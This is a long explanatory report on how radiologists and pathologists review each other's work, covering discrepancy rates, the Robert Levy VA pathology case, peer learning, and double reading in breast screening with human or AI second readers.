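Abujudeh, Boland and colleagues (2010), in *Abdominal and pelvic computed tomography (CT) interpretation*, removed much of the first report's influence when measuring discrepancies. They randomly selected 90 CT scans that three experienced abdominal radiologists had already reported. Without seeing the earlier reports, each radiologist then reread 60 of the scans, 30 that they had originally read and 30 that one of the other two had read.

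The new reading had a major discrepancy with a colleague's report in 26% of cases and with the radiologist's own earlier report in 32%. Each percentage comes from only 90 comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance and does not show that radiologists agree more with their colleagues than with themselves.

Like the pathologists who changed their own diagnoses of atypia, radiologists can judge the same borderline finding differently on different days. Differences in expertise cannot explain why they disagree with their own earlier readings.

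These percentages are not error rates, because the major discrepancies included disagreements about whether an abnormality had changed since an earlier scan and whether to recommend further tests, as well as missed findings.

Differences in the scans reviewed and the findings recorded also help explain the gap between 26% and RADPEER's rate of about 3%. Abdominal CTs show many organs and often contain several abnormalities, while RADPEER also covers simple X-rays and mammograms. O'Keeffe and colleagues point out that research studies tend to include more abnormal scans, and that researchers record a wider range of findings than an ordinary report would mention. Most discrepancies are missed findings, so reviewers have fewer chances to disagree when most of the scans are normal.

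Case mix probably doesn't explain everything, though, because Guérin and colleagues found a 15.1% rate when blinded readers reviewed ordinary outpatient head CTs.

### Why reviewers record so few discrepancies

A RADPEER reviewer starts with the colleague's conclusion, which can bias the reviewer's own reading towards it. The task also differs from that in a blinded study, where both radiologists write down what they see and someone compares the results. A RADPEER reviewer only has to decide whether an existing report is good enough, and may accept one that differs from what the reviewer would have written.

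The newer scan should instead raise the number of errors reported, because it helps the reviewer see what the colleague missed on the old images. This makes the low error rates in these programmes more striking.

In the Irish audit, the radiologists had only the provisional report and the images the sonographer had saved. If a sonographer missed a tumour during the scan, the saved images might not have shown it. Tyler and colleagues cite an older study that avoided this problem by having a sonographer and a radiologist separately scan the same 100 patients, without knowing each other's findings. The two sets of results fell short of acceptable agreement in 4% of cases, about ten times the Irish rate. The comparison is rough, because the study involved only one sonographer and one radiologist and the second scan could itself have produced different images, but it shows how much an audit of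 saved images could overlook.

#### Which cases get a score

RADPEER can review a scan only if the patient comes back for another one. If a missed cancer leads the patient to switch hospitals, or the patient dies before having another scan, the miss may never be reviewed. Patients who return are also more likely to have a known disease, which can make their earlier scans harder to read than average. This selection could therefore raise or lower the reported error rate.

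Reviewers' choices are more likely to lower the reported error rate. They are supposed to score every suitable earlier examination, but O'Keeffe and colleagues say that radiologists skip reviews when they are busy, and probably skip the most complex cases first.

Random selection by software helps only if people review the cases it selects. In Edmonton, the radiologists completed 76% of the reviews, but one of them completed just 26%. Some reviews were missing for technical reasons, such as old images that the system could not retrieve. If the 535 unreviewed cases had a discrepancy rate of 5%, reviewing them would have raised the overall rate from 0.7% to about 1.7%. There is no evidence that their rate was that high, but this possibility cannot be ruled out when many reviews are missing.

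#### Time

Scoring takes time that radiologists could spend on patients waiting for a report. In the RADPEER pilot, fewer than a tenth of the radiologists completed more than 200 reviews, even though they had volunteered. At the children's hospital that Swanson and colleagues studied, radiologists completed an average of 53% of their reviews over a year. Completion rose from 42% to 76% after the department began sending each radiologist a monthly participation report.

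Such reports ensure that people enter scores, but not that they read carefully. A score of 1 is the quickest way to finish a review, because it requires no discussion and no decision about how serious the error was. A department could therefore reach full participation with a discrepancy rate close to zero because its radiologists hurried through their reviews.

#### Criticising a colleague by name

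The reviewer usually knows who wrote the first report and may be friendly with that person. In Edmonton, each radiologist received the results of every review of their work and had to re-examine the case whenever the score was 2 or higher. A quality committee then looked at all the cases scored 3 or 4, and some were presented at meetings or on a website for the whole practice. Reviewers therefore had good reason not to record minor criticisms.

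The scores fit this explanation. Minor discrepancies are normally more common than serious ones, and in the earlier RADPEER studies 2s greatly outnumbered 3s and 4s. But the Edmonton reviewers gave only two 2s, compared with ten 3s and 4s. Swanson and colleagues found more direct evidence in the reviewers' comments on cases scored 1. Some comments contained criticisms that should have earned a 2.

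Borgstede and colleagues reported that the rate of disagreement fell by 0.5% for every ten additional radiologists in a practice. If personal ties were the main reason for leniency, larger practices should report more discrepancies, because people there know one another less well. However, larger practices may also have more specialists, who make fewer mistakes in their own fields.

#### Disagreement over the score

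Even reviewers who want to be candid have to decide what score a case deserves. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, Bender, Linnau and colleagues (2012) asked 21 specialist radiologists to score 25 cases from a hospital's database of known discrepancies. The radiologists saw the images, the reason for the scan and a description of the discrepancy, but no names or original reports.

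Raters in the study by Bender and colleagues agreed barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.11. Kappa rose to 0.20 when the researchers asked only whether a case scored 3 or 4, high enough for further review. For 20 of the 25 cases, the raters disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy at all.

All 20 cases were disputed, which probably makes the scores look somewhat less reliable than they are in everyday use, because kappa tends to be lower when there are no easy cases to agree on. With 21 raters, a single dissenter was enough for a case to be included. But disputed cases determine a programme's discrepancy rate, and the raters still disagreed after the names were removed. Anonymity might make reviewers more candid, but it would not settle what a radiologist "should usually" see.

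A committee can make the final decision more consistent. In Edmonton, the quality committee reviewed all ten cases scored 3 or 4 and judged every one to be an error. It did not review the cases scored 1, so it could remove unfair criticism but not add criticism that the reviewers had withheld.

#### Lawsuits and reprisals

Some radiologists worry that a low score could be used in a malpractice case or count against a colleague at their next evaluation. American states generally limit the use of peer-review records in court, but the protection varies. O'Keeffe and colleagues list possible legal and regulatory consequences among the drawbacks of peer review. The effect of these worries on scores is hard to measure, because a reviewer who doesn't report an error out of fear enters the same score as one who sees nothing wrong. The clearest evidence about reprisals comes from a pathology department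 where one reviewer worked for the person under review.

### The case of Robert Levy

Robert Levy was chief of pathology at the veterans' hospital in Fayetteville, Arkansas, from 2005 until the hospital suspended him in October 2017. He later admitted that he had been an alcoholic for 30 years. *Pathology Oversight Failures at the Veterans Health Care System of the Ozarks* (2021), an investigation by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes how his mistakes escaped routine review.

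The department required a second pathologist to reread 10% of most kinds of case. A second pathologist also had to confirm every new cancer diagnosis, except for two common skin cancers, before the final report went out. If the two pathologists disagreed, they had to get a third opinion.

Levy was the hospital's only pathologist for his first few years. In 2008 the hospital hired a second, who reported to him, and the two began reviewing each other's cases. The subordinate told investigators of worries about disagreeing with Levy, who wrote the subordinate's performance evaluations. The two were on bad terms and exchanged their second readings on sticky notes, which let Levy ignore or alter the results without leaving a trace.

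Levy also chaired the three committees that passed quality data to the hospital's leaders. The minutes of one committee recorded no major discrepancies from November 2009 to September 2017, and the inspector general found no sign that anyone on the committee had questioned this. The chief of staff, a psychiatrist, used the peer-review results when recommending that Levy keep his right to practise.

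Levy invented some of the second opinions he recorded. In 2014 he diagnosed a patient with lymphoma and wrote in the record that another pathologist agreed, although that pathologist had told him otherwise. A few days later he changed the diagnosis to a different cancer, which was also wrong, and didn't tell the patient's doctors, who continued to treat the patient for lymphoma. The patient died about five months after the first diagnosis.

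#### Warnings and partial reviews

In March 2016 Levy came to work with a very high blood alcohol level, and the hospital suspended him. That August the subordinate sent the chief of staff a list of 103 cases. Levy had allegedly recorded a false agreement in 76 of them, all prostate biopsies. In the other 27, the two pathologists had disagreed about whether the patient had cancer or what type it was.

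A visiting pathologist reviewed 45 of Levy's other cases and changed the diagnosis in four, but nobody checked the 103 cases on the list before Levy returned in October. The chief of staff suspected that the subordinate was trying to get Levy fired.

The hospital then planned to review about 250 of Levy's new cases over three months. It ended the review three weeks early and rated it successful. The reviewer had listed 20 cases with "problems" but no major errors. When other pathologists later reread all 494 cases from those weeks, they found diagnostic discrepancies in 69, or 14%.

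#### What the full rereading found

After the hospital suspended Levy again, the department had pathologists review all 33,902 cases he had diagnosed there, of which 30,362 still had a slide to examine. The reviewers found 589 major discrepancies (1.9%), which could have harmed the patient's care, and 2,440 lesser discrepancies in diagnosis (8.0%). The hospital identified 34 patients or families it had to tell about a serious harm. In 2020 Levy pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter and mail fraud, and a court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

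The reviewers found 383 of the major discrepancies in cases from 2010 to 2017. An honest and equally thorough review of a random 10% of those cases should have found about 38. Luck therefore can't plausibly explain the committee's zeros.

VA OIG is less sure that the routine review would have worked even if Levy had been honest. Some evidence supports that doubt. The subordinate told investigators that a random 20% sample of Levy's cases in 2016 had revealed no errors, although the hospital's managers said they knew of no such review. The later reviewers also knew they were part of an unusual investigation, which may have made them look harder than a colleague would during routine review.

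Even a correct rate might not have alarmed anyone. Levy's 1.9% is not far above the College of American Pathologists' median of 1.2% for reviews within an institution, though it is five times the 0.36% that Raab and colleagues found by random review in one department. Guidance from Levy's own department treated any rate above 0.7% as a cause for concern, and he exceeded that in every full year he worked. But a typical institution in the College's figures would exceed it too, so a threshold that low would put many competent pathologists under investigation.

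### From scoring to peer learning

Critics of scoring argue that it discourages people from revealing the mistakes it is supposed to find. In *Building a Culture of Quality Improvement*, Sharpe says that a department can understand its errors only if people reveal them, and that this requires a culture that avoids blame. He presents peer learning as an alternative to scores.

In a peer-learning programme, radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, including good catches as well as misses. Someone removes the names and chooses cases for a meeting, where the group discusses what made the finding difficult and how to avoid a similar mistake, and nobody grades the radiologist. Health Imaging describes how the radiology department at Massachusetts General Hospital switched to peer learning, and Orenstein reports in *Peerless Review* that it was replacing scored review more widely.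 The College now also accepts a suitable peer-learning programme for accreditation.

*Transition From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (Donnelly et al., 2018) describes the first 16 months after one department switched. Radiologists reviewed 12,197 cases and identified 1,140 learning opportunities, or 9.3%. The number of cases they volunteered each month rose over the period, and in a survey they described the new process as positive and not punitive.

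Learning opportunities were far more common in cases that radiologists volunteered (96.3%) than in those chosen at random (3.9%). These figures imply that about 720 volunteered cases produced roughly 60% of the learning opportunities, while around 11,500 random reviews produced the rest. Volunteering, like targeted review in pathology, finds useful cases more efficiently than random selection.

It also makes the overall percentage meaningless as a measure of error. If the radiologists had volunteered twice as many cases with the same yield, the 9.3% would have risen to about 14%, with no change in how well anyone read scans. The random cases are a better guide, and their rate of 3.9% is close to the discrepancy rates in RADPEER studies, even though "learning opportunity" is a broader category than discrepancy. Removing the scores apparently made radiologists more willing to volunteer cases,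 but there is little sign that it helped random review find much more.

None of these results shows that radiologists went on to make fewer mistakes. Showing that would require measuring accuracy before and after the change, and a programme that stops computing rates loses one of the few measures it had.

#### What a department loses without a rate

Peer-review scores were never very good at identifying radiologists who err unusually often, although that ability is the obvious loss when a department stops scoring. Suppose each radiologist receives 100 reviews a year, and reviewers give a serious score in 0.6% of an average radiologist's cases, as in Edmonton. An average radiologist then has about a 55% chance of receiving no serious scores that year, and one with twice the rate of serious scores still has a 30% chance. Departments would need many more reviews, or several years of them, to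 tell the two apart, and differences in how strictly reviewers score would make it harder still.

A rate is more useful for a whole department, because the numbers are larger. A department that rereads a random sample the same way every year can at least see whether its discrepancies are becoming more or less common. Peer learning cannot show this, because the number of cases depends on how willing people are to submit them.

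Peer learning might not have stopped Levy either. His subordinate was willing to report problems and kept copies of some of the notes, but a chief who controls the meetings can leave out his own mistakes as easily as he can alter the statistics. Under either system, a better safeguard would have been an outside pathologist who chose the cases and reported to someone other than Levy.

Departments could use volunteered cases for teaching and a separate random sample, preferably read blind, to estimate the discrepancy rate. The random sample need not be large, and removing the radiologists' names would make the review less threatening.

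The American College of Radiology (ACR) has announced RADPEER QI, a product that combines scoring and peer learning. ACR's *Next-Generation Peer Review with Peer Learning* describes it as a single platform on which radiologists can submit routine reviews and discuss cases at meetings. It will let departments track learning opportunities, organise case conferences and appoint someone to lead them. The ACR announced the launch for summer 2026, and in early July its *RADPEER QI* still described the product as forthcoming.

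RADPEER QI is meant to replace RADPEER while keeping its familiar review process. If reviewers continue to score reports they have already read, the new meetings may help them learn more from the discrepancies they record, but the discrepancy rate will still exclude many that a blinded reader would find.

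## Double reading in breast screening, with a human or an AI second reader

Breast screening is the best test of double reading because it can reveal some of the errors that both readers make. In much of Europe, two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a third reader or a group settles disagreements. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* calls this the European standard, while single reading is the norm in the United States. Programmes record each reader's verdict, and cancer registries later show which women developed cancer after two negative readings, a follow-up that peer-review scoring lacks.

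### What the readers disagree about

BreastScreen Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a score of 2 or more, they discuss the images, with a third radiologist if they cannot agree. They then recall the woman for further tests or dismiss the finding. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women screened in the programme between 2006 and 2017.

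For 7.4% of the women, about 35,800 in all, one radiologist gave a score of 1 and the other a higher score. The programme recalled 8,810 of these women and found cancer in 697. Another 340, whose findings the radiologists had dismissed, learned that they had cancer by the time of the next screening. That leaves about 97% of the discrepancies, in which nobody found a cancer during those two years. Anyone who counted every discrepancy as a miss by the more relaxed reader would be wrong nearly every time. (A score of 2, which means "probably benign", is enough to create a discrepancy.)

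Disagreement was much more common among women with cancer. One of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal in 23% of the 3,024 cancers the programme found at screening.

### What a second reader adds

The largest study, *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018), analysed a year of records from 33 centres in England, covering 805,206 women. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them. Recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19%, but after arbitration the centres recalled 4.08%. Of the 7,055 cancers the centres found, the second reader alone had flagged 627 (8.9%).

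The English system therefore found up to 627 more cancers than the first reader alone would have, while recalling about 5,400 fewer women. The true gain is probably a little smaller, because arbitration may have dismissed some cancers that the first reader had flagged. The recall rate is low partly because the centres arbitrate often. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, some of the 46 English centres it covers arbitrate even when both readers want to recall the woman.

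In the south of the Netherlands, radiologists read 99,013 mammograms without knowing each other's verdicts, and the programme recalled every woman whom either of them flagged. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, report the results:

| | First reader alone | Both readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 (3.0%) | 3,540 (3.6%) |
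| Cancers found | 616 | 698 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 2,842 |

Without arbitration, the second reader found 82 more cancers but also added 530 false-positive recalls, or between six and seven for each extra cancer.

A single reader could also find more cancers by recalling more women. To estimate how many more, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) asked 21 Dutch radiologists to rate their suspicion on a sliding scale during ordinary screening sessions (*Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*). The ratings suggest that a radiologist who recalled an extra 0.5% of women would find about 0.14 more cancers per 1,000. In the study by Coolen and colleagues, the second reader recalled an extra 0.6% and found 0.8 more cancers per 1,000. The studies cover different years and count cancers slightly differently, but the large gap suggests that second readers see cancers the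 first reader overlooked, and are not just more willing to recall women.

The second reader alone found 11.7% of the cancers in the Dutch study, compared with 8.9% in England. Blinding may partly explain the difference, since British reporting systems let the second reader see the first reader's opinion. In Norway, where the readings are independent, an average reader alone found about 11.5%.

The Dutch study also provides a little direct evidence of shared errors. The radiographers who take the mammograms are not official readers, but they note whether they would recall the woman. When a radiographer was suspicious and both radiologists were not, a supervising radiologist looked again. This led to 22 more recalls and the detection of six cancers that both radiologists had passed as normal.

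#### Whether the extra cancers are worth finding

Double reading costs more than single reading, and some of the extra cancers it finds might never have harmed the woman. In England, 30.5% of the cancers that only the second reader found were ductal carcinoma in situ, compared with 22.0% of the rest. The invasive ones were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm compared with 16.7 mm, and tended to be less aggressive. Screening aims to find cancers while they are small, but the number of extra cancers does not show how many would have grown too slowly to cause trouble in the woman's lifetime.

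Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, concluded that a second reader was probably not worth the money. Among 28,636 women in Barcelona, two readers found 148 cancers and the first reader alone would have found 137. Finding each extra cancer cost €16,684, about twice the average cost per cancer found with single reading.

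They describe the two detection rates as similar because the difference was not statistically significant. But with so few cancers, the study could not reliably have detected an 8% gain, which is close to what the much larger English study found. Coolen and colleagues also point out that screening radiologists account for less than a tenth of the €66 cost of a Dutch screening examination. The Barcelona study still raises a fair question about value for money, but answering it would require knowing how much the patients gained from earlier treatment.

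### Cancers that appear after a negative result

An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next screening is due. Many of these tumours were not visible at screening, so not every interval cancer is a mistake by both readers. Some were too small or had not yet formed. Others do not show up on a mammogram even after the woman has noticed a lump, often because dense breast tissue hides them.

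Radiologists tell these cases apart by going back to the screening mammogram, usually with the later images beside it. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, collected many such reviews. Depending on the review, radiologists judged that about 14% to 35% of interval cancers had been missed, and in most reviews the figure was 20% to 25%. Other interval cancers had shown "minimal signs", too faint to justify a recall.

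The timing of interval cancers is consistent with most of them not having been visible at screening. In the British programme, which screens women every three years, the rate was 5.5 per 10,000 women in the first year after screening, 11.3 in the second and 12.2 in the third. If most of these cancers had been visible, more of them would probably have been diagnosed early. Reviewers of 800 Dutch interval cancers judged that 31% of those diagnosed in the first year had been missed, compared with 19% of those diagnosed in the second.

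Reviews from the last two years found similar results. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, found visible signs in 31% of 119 Swiss cases. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 cancers that appeared after screening with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays. The reviewers classed 17% as missed and another 22% as having minimal but significant signs, so either 17% or 39% of the cancers were avoidable, depending on whether those signs should have led to a recall.

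Hindsight makes a cancer easier to see. In an experiment described by Houssami and Hunter, Ciatto and colleagues gave six radiologists the same 100 mammograms three times, two weeks apart. Twenty of the women had later developed interval cancers. When the radiologists did not know this, they classed an average of 24% of the cancers as missed. The figure rose to 33% when they knew they were reviewing interval cancers, and to 42% when they also had the mammograms from the time of diagnosis. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 cancers, but the same radiologists read the same images each time, so the increase came from the added information.

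### Estimating the shared misses in Norway

The Norwegian figures can be used to check the capture-recapture estimate of how many cancers both readers missed. The estimate is the number of cancers that only the first reader found, multiplied by the number that only the second found and divided by the number that both found. Both radiologists had flagged 2,327 of the screen-detected cancers, and only one had flagged the other 697. Martiniussen and colleagues do not say how the 697 divide between first and second readers, but the estimate is highest if they divide equally, when it is 348.5 × 348.5 / 2,327, or about 52. If the radiologists missed cancers independently of each other, they should have missed at most about 52 of the same cancers.

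Yet 735 women developed an interval cancer after both radiologists had scored their mammograms as normal. If 20% to 25% of those cancers were visible on the mammograms, both radiologists missed about 150 to 180 cancers, roughly three times the capture-recapture estimate. The correlation between their errors on visible cancers would then be about 0.2, and each radiologist would have missed about 16% of the visible cancers, instead of the 13% implied by the estimate.

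Hindsight probably inflates the figure of 150 to 180, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The estimate of 52 would be right if only 7% of the 735 cancers had been visible. The lowest figure among the reviews that Houssami and Hunter describe as blinded was 15%, which would give 110 shared misses. However, these reviewers had an advantage over screening radiologists, because their sets contained unusually many cancers, which may have made them more suspicious than usual.

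The estimate also leaves out 117 interval cancers in women whom at least one radiologist had flagged but the consensus discussion had dismissed. In 97 cases one radiologist had flagged the woman, and in the other 20 both had. If they had flagged the tumour itself, these were failures of the discussion and not shared misses, but some radiologists may have been worried about a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. Counting all 117 as cancers that the readers had found raises the estimate from 52 to 67.

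Cancers found at the next screening are harder to interpret. Among the women who returned two years later, 1,650 had a cancer after two normal scores, more than twice the number of interval cancers. Some of these tumours must have been visible on the earlier mammograms. In an Australian study, *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024), experts reviewed the previous mammograms of 729 women with screen-detected cancer. Two radiologists had passed all of those mammograms as normal, but the experts judged that the cancer had been visible and missed in about 25%.

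The table shows what happens if the calculation includes next-round cancers, again assuming that 20% to 25% of those with two normal scores had been visible:

| Cancers included | Flagged by both | Flagged by one | Most that both would miss if independent | Shared misses suggested by reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 2,327 | 697 | 52 | 150–180 |
| Plus interval cancers dismissed at consensus | 2,347 | 794 | 67 | 150–180 |
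| Plus next-round cancers | 2,381 | 1,037 | 113 | 480–600 |

The last row is the least certain because a tumour that caused no symptoms for two more years may have been very faint at first. But in every row, the reviews suggest at least twice as many shared misses as independent readers would produce.

### AI as one of the two readers

A screening programme can use AI to replace one of the two readers, to decide which mammograms need two readers, or to warn a radiologist who is about to pass a suspicious image as normal. Only the first use is double reading in the usual sense. Replacing a reader or sending some mammograms to only one saves reading time, while a warning adds to it because the radiologist has to look again.

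The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest study so far because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. According to Lund University, the AI scored each mammogram for risk, used the score to send it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises the trial's earlier results, in which AI-supported screening needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers.

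*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover about 106,000 women. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so the trial shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse but does not establish that it prevented interval cancers. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity, with interval cancers counted as misses, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it.

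The improvement in sensitivity looks more impressive than the change in interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, but that the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the roughly 76 additional cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused symptoms. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), though the trial was too small to rule out chance.

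Germany's PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with AI support with 201,079 women whose radiologists did not use it. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. More than half of the extra detections were ductal carcinoma in situ.

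The adjustment matters because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some opened it for mammograms it had already labelled normal and went back to their old software for the rest, which made the AI group look healthier than it was. The researchers changed their original analysis to correct for this. Their results held up in several checks, but a randomised trial would have avoided the problem. The report was also published too early to include interval cancers.

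The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study comes closest to simply replacing the second radiologist with AI. It compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists on the same women. According to Eisemann and colleagues, the radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers and recalled 4% fewer women, although the 95% interval for the increase in cancers found began at zero.

### Whether AI finds what both humans missed

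In PRAIM, the radiologist first read the mammogram without help. If the radiologist called it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the area. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, and the resulting recalls led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, compared with one confirmed miss for every 150 flags from the chest X-ray software that Topff and colleagues tested.

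Without the alerts, many of these 204 cancers would probably have gone undetected. Eisemann and colleagues say that all of them would have, but an alert required only one radiologist to have called the mammogram normal, and the other might have flagged it anyway. Radiologists also found 20 cancers on mammograms that the AI had labelled normal.

Other studies have run AI on old mammograms from women whose later history is known. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on mammograms from 115,973 British women, with 39 months of follow-up. Several of the researchers work for Google. The system flagged 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer and 25% of those whose cancer was found at the next screening.

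These figures overstate how many tumours the AI found. It marked the precise spot in only 58% of the interval cancers it flagged, so it located perhaps 15% of all interval cancers. In the tomosynthesis study, AI marked the right place in 16 of the 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in 11. A programme that recalled those 11 women might have found the cancer with further tests, or it might equally have cleared the marked spot and sent them home.

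Kelly and colleagues also paired the AI with the first human reader and compared the result with the two original readers. The human-AI pair detected 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had detected. Some of this advantage came from the AI's lower threshold, as it flagged 6.5% of women for recall and the first reader flagged 5.5%. But an extra percentage point of recalls seems unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the AI probably detected some things that a second human would not.

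#### What happens at arbitration

A cancer that only the AI flags still has to survive arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with the same Google system and 45,602 women from two London centres. Working in pairs, 22 readers arbitrated the cases that would have needed it, with either the original second reader or the AI in the second place. The table shows the percentage of women flagged before arbitration and the percentage whom the arbitrators would have recalled:

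| Women's later history | Two humans: before | Two humans: after | Human and AI: before | Human and AI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancer (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancer at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| No cancer (44,879) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

The bottom row is a useful baseline, because readers who flagged women at random would flag the same percentage in every row. Before arbitration, the human and AI pair flagged women with interval cancers at nearly three times the rate of women without cancer, while two humans flagged them at less than twice the rate. Arbitration then removed most of the difference between the pairs. Of the 136 interval cancers, 12 were still flagged for the human and AI pair and eight for the two humans.

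The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Experts had marked the tumour's true location for 84 of them. For 36 of these women, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had little reason to agree. For the other 48, it had marked at least one cancer correctly.

One reason may be that the arbitrators could see a woman's earlier mammograms, while the AI assessed only the current ones. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with half of all women sent to arbitration in the AI arm. A spot that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, so comparing images helps avoid false alarms, but it can also make a slow-growing cancer look harmless.

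Similar losses would shrink the benefits that other studies project. In *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022) applied a different AI system to 122,969 Norwegian examinations. With AI as one of the two readers, between 77 and 100 of the 205 interval cancers would have gone to a consensus discussion, depending on the threshold. If Norwegian radiologists had recalled about the same proportion of these women as the London arbitrators did, they would have recalled only 20 to 30. At the lower threshold, they would also have had to discuss 17,394 examinations instead of 10,790.

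#### How the threshold affects discrepancies

An AI reader gives each mammogram a score, and someone must set the threshold above which a score counts as suspicious. Kelly and colleagues chose thresholds using images from around 2016, then ran the system alongside normal screening at 12 London sites across two services in 2023 and 2024, without affecting anyone's care. The system flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

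The system ranked cancers above normal mammograms about as well as it had on the old images. Among other changes, newer X-ray machines tended to produce higher scores, and the human readers had become more selective. After the researchers raised the thresholds, the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Anyone measuring the humans' errors by their disagreements with the AI would have seen a sudden improvement, even though only the thresholds had changed.

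### The labels an AI learns from

AI systems learn to read mammograms from examples labelled as cancer or normal. If the labels come only from radiologists' reports, every cancer that a radiologist missed is labelled normal. The AI then learns to ignore the same faint signs, which makes its errors more like the radiologists' and reduces its value as a second reader. It will also disagree with radiologists less, so it may appear more accurate than it is.

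Testing an AI on such labels creates the same problem. Suppose a set of mammograms contains 100 visible cancers, of which the radiologists reported 80. An AI that copies the radiologists will score 100%, even though it misses 20 cancers. Another AI finds 75 of the reported cancers and 10 of the unreported ones. It finds more cancers, 85 in all, but it will score only 94%, and the 10 unreported cancers it found will count as false alarms.

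Biopsy results are more reliable than reports, but they mainly correct overcalls. Radiologists do not order a biopsy of a tumour they have not noticed, so a missed cancer keeps its normal label until it is found later. Follow-up identifies many of these missed cancers. The developers of the AI in PRAIM used reports, biopsy results and outlines that radiologists had drawn on more than 200,000 images, and they confirmed the normal examples by checking the women's next screening. This should have removed many missed cancers from the normal group, but it would not necessarily have taught the AI what those cancers looked like earlier unless the developers also added the earlier images as examples of cancer.

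Imperfect labels may do less harm than this suggests. If one radiologist overlooks a kind of tumour that most colleagues would spot, correct labels will outnumber wrong ones, and an AI trained on all of them could become more reliable than any one radiologist. Training on many radiologists' labels does not help with tumours that most radiologists overlook, because most of the labels for those tumours are wrong.

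An AI reader's measured sensitivity depends heavily on follow-up. When Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers found at screening, the AI's sensitivity was 91%. When they added interval cancers and those found at the next screening, it fell to 54%. Many of the added cancers were probably invisible at the time, so the lower figure overstates the AI's failures. But the higher figure leaves out every cancer that both human readers missed, so it cannot show whether the AI would have caught any of them.

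Even with good labels, AI may struggle with the same images as radiologists. Jiang and colleagues retrained two AI models on Australian mammograms, using biopsy-confirmed cancers. The models detected 83% and 80% of the cancers that two radiologists had missed at an earlier screening, compared with 90% and 87% of the others. But they also detected about 89% and 87% of the cancers that experts could not see on the earlier mammograms even in hindsight, so they were probably reading the later mammograms, on which the programme had already found the cancer. The results therefore may not support the researchers' suggestion that AI could catch four-fifths of the missed cancers.

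The results still show which cancers are harder to detect. Cancers that radiologists had once missed remained harder for both models two or more years later. The models also did worse when two expert radiologists drew boxes around the tumour in different places. The better model found 95.5% of the cancers where the boxes matched almost perfectly and 90.8% of those where they matched poorly.

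## Why readers with the same training miss the same things

Two readers can make the same mistake for several reasons. The abnormality may be so faint that most people would miss it. The readers may have learned the same criteria for what counts as cancer, or they may concentrate on the same features of an image and neglect the rest. The second reader may have seen the first one's conclusion, or both may have relied on the same misleading note from the referring doctor. A hospital that wants fewer shared errors needs to know what causes them, because a reader from another country will not help much with a barely visible tumour, and hiding the first report will not help if both readers learned the same wrong rule.

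### Cases that are hard for everyone

Norwegian screening radiologists miss the same abnormalities more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the faintness of some abnormalities could alone explain the whole excess. The best remedy is usually a different test, such as an ultrasound scan of a dense breast, because another reader of the same mammogram would also have trouble seeing a faint abnormality.

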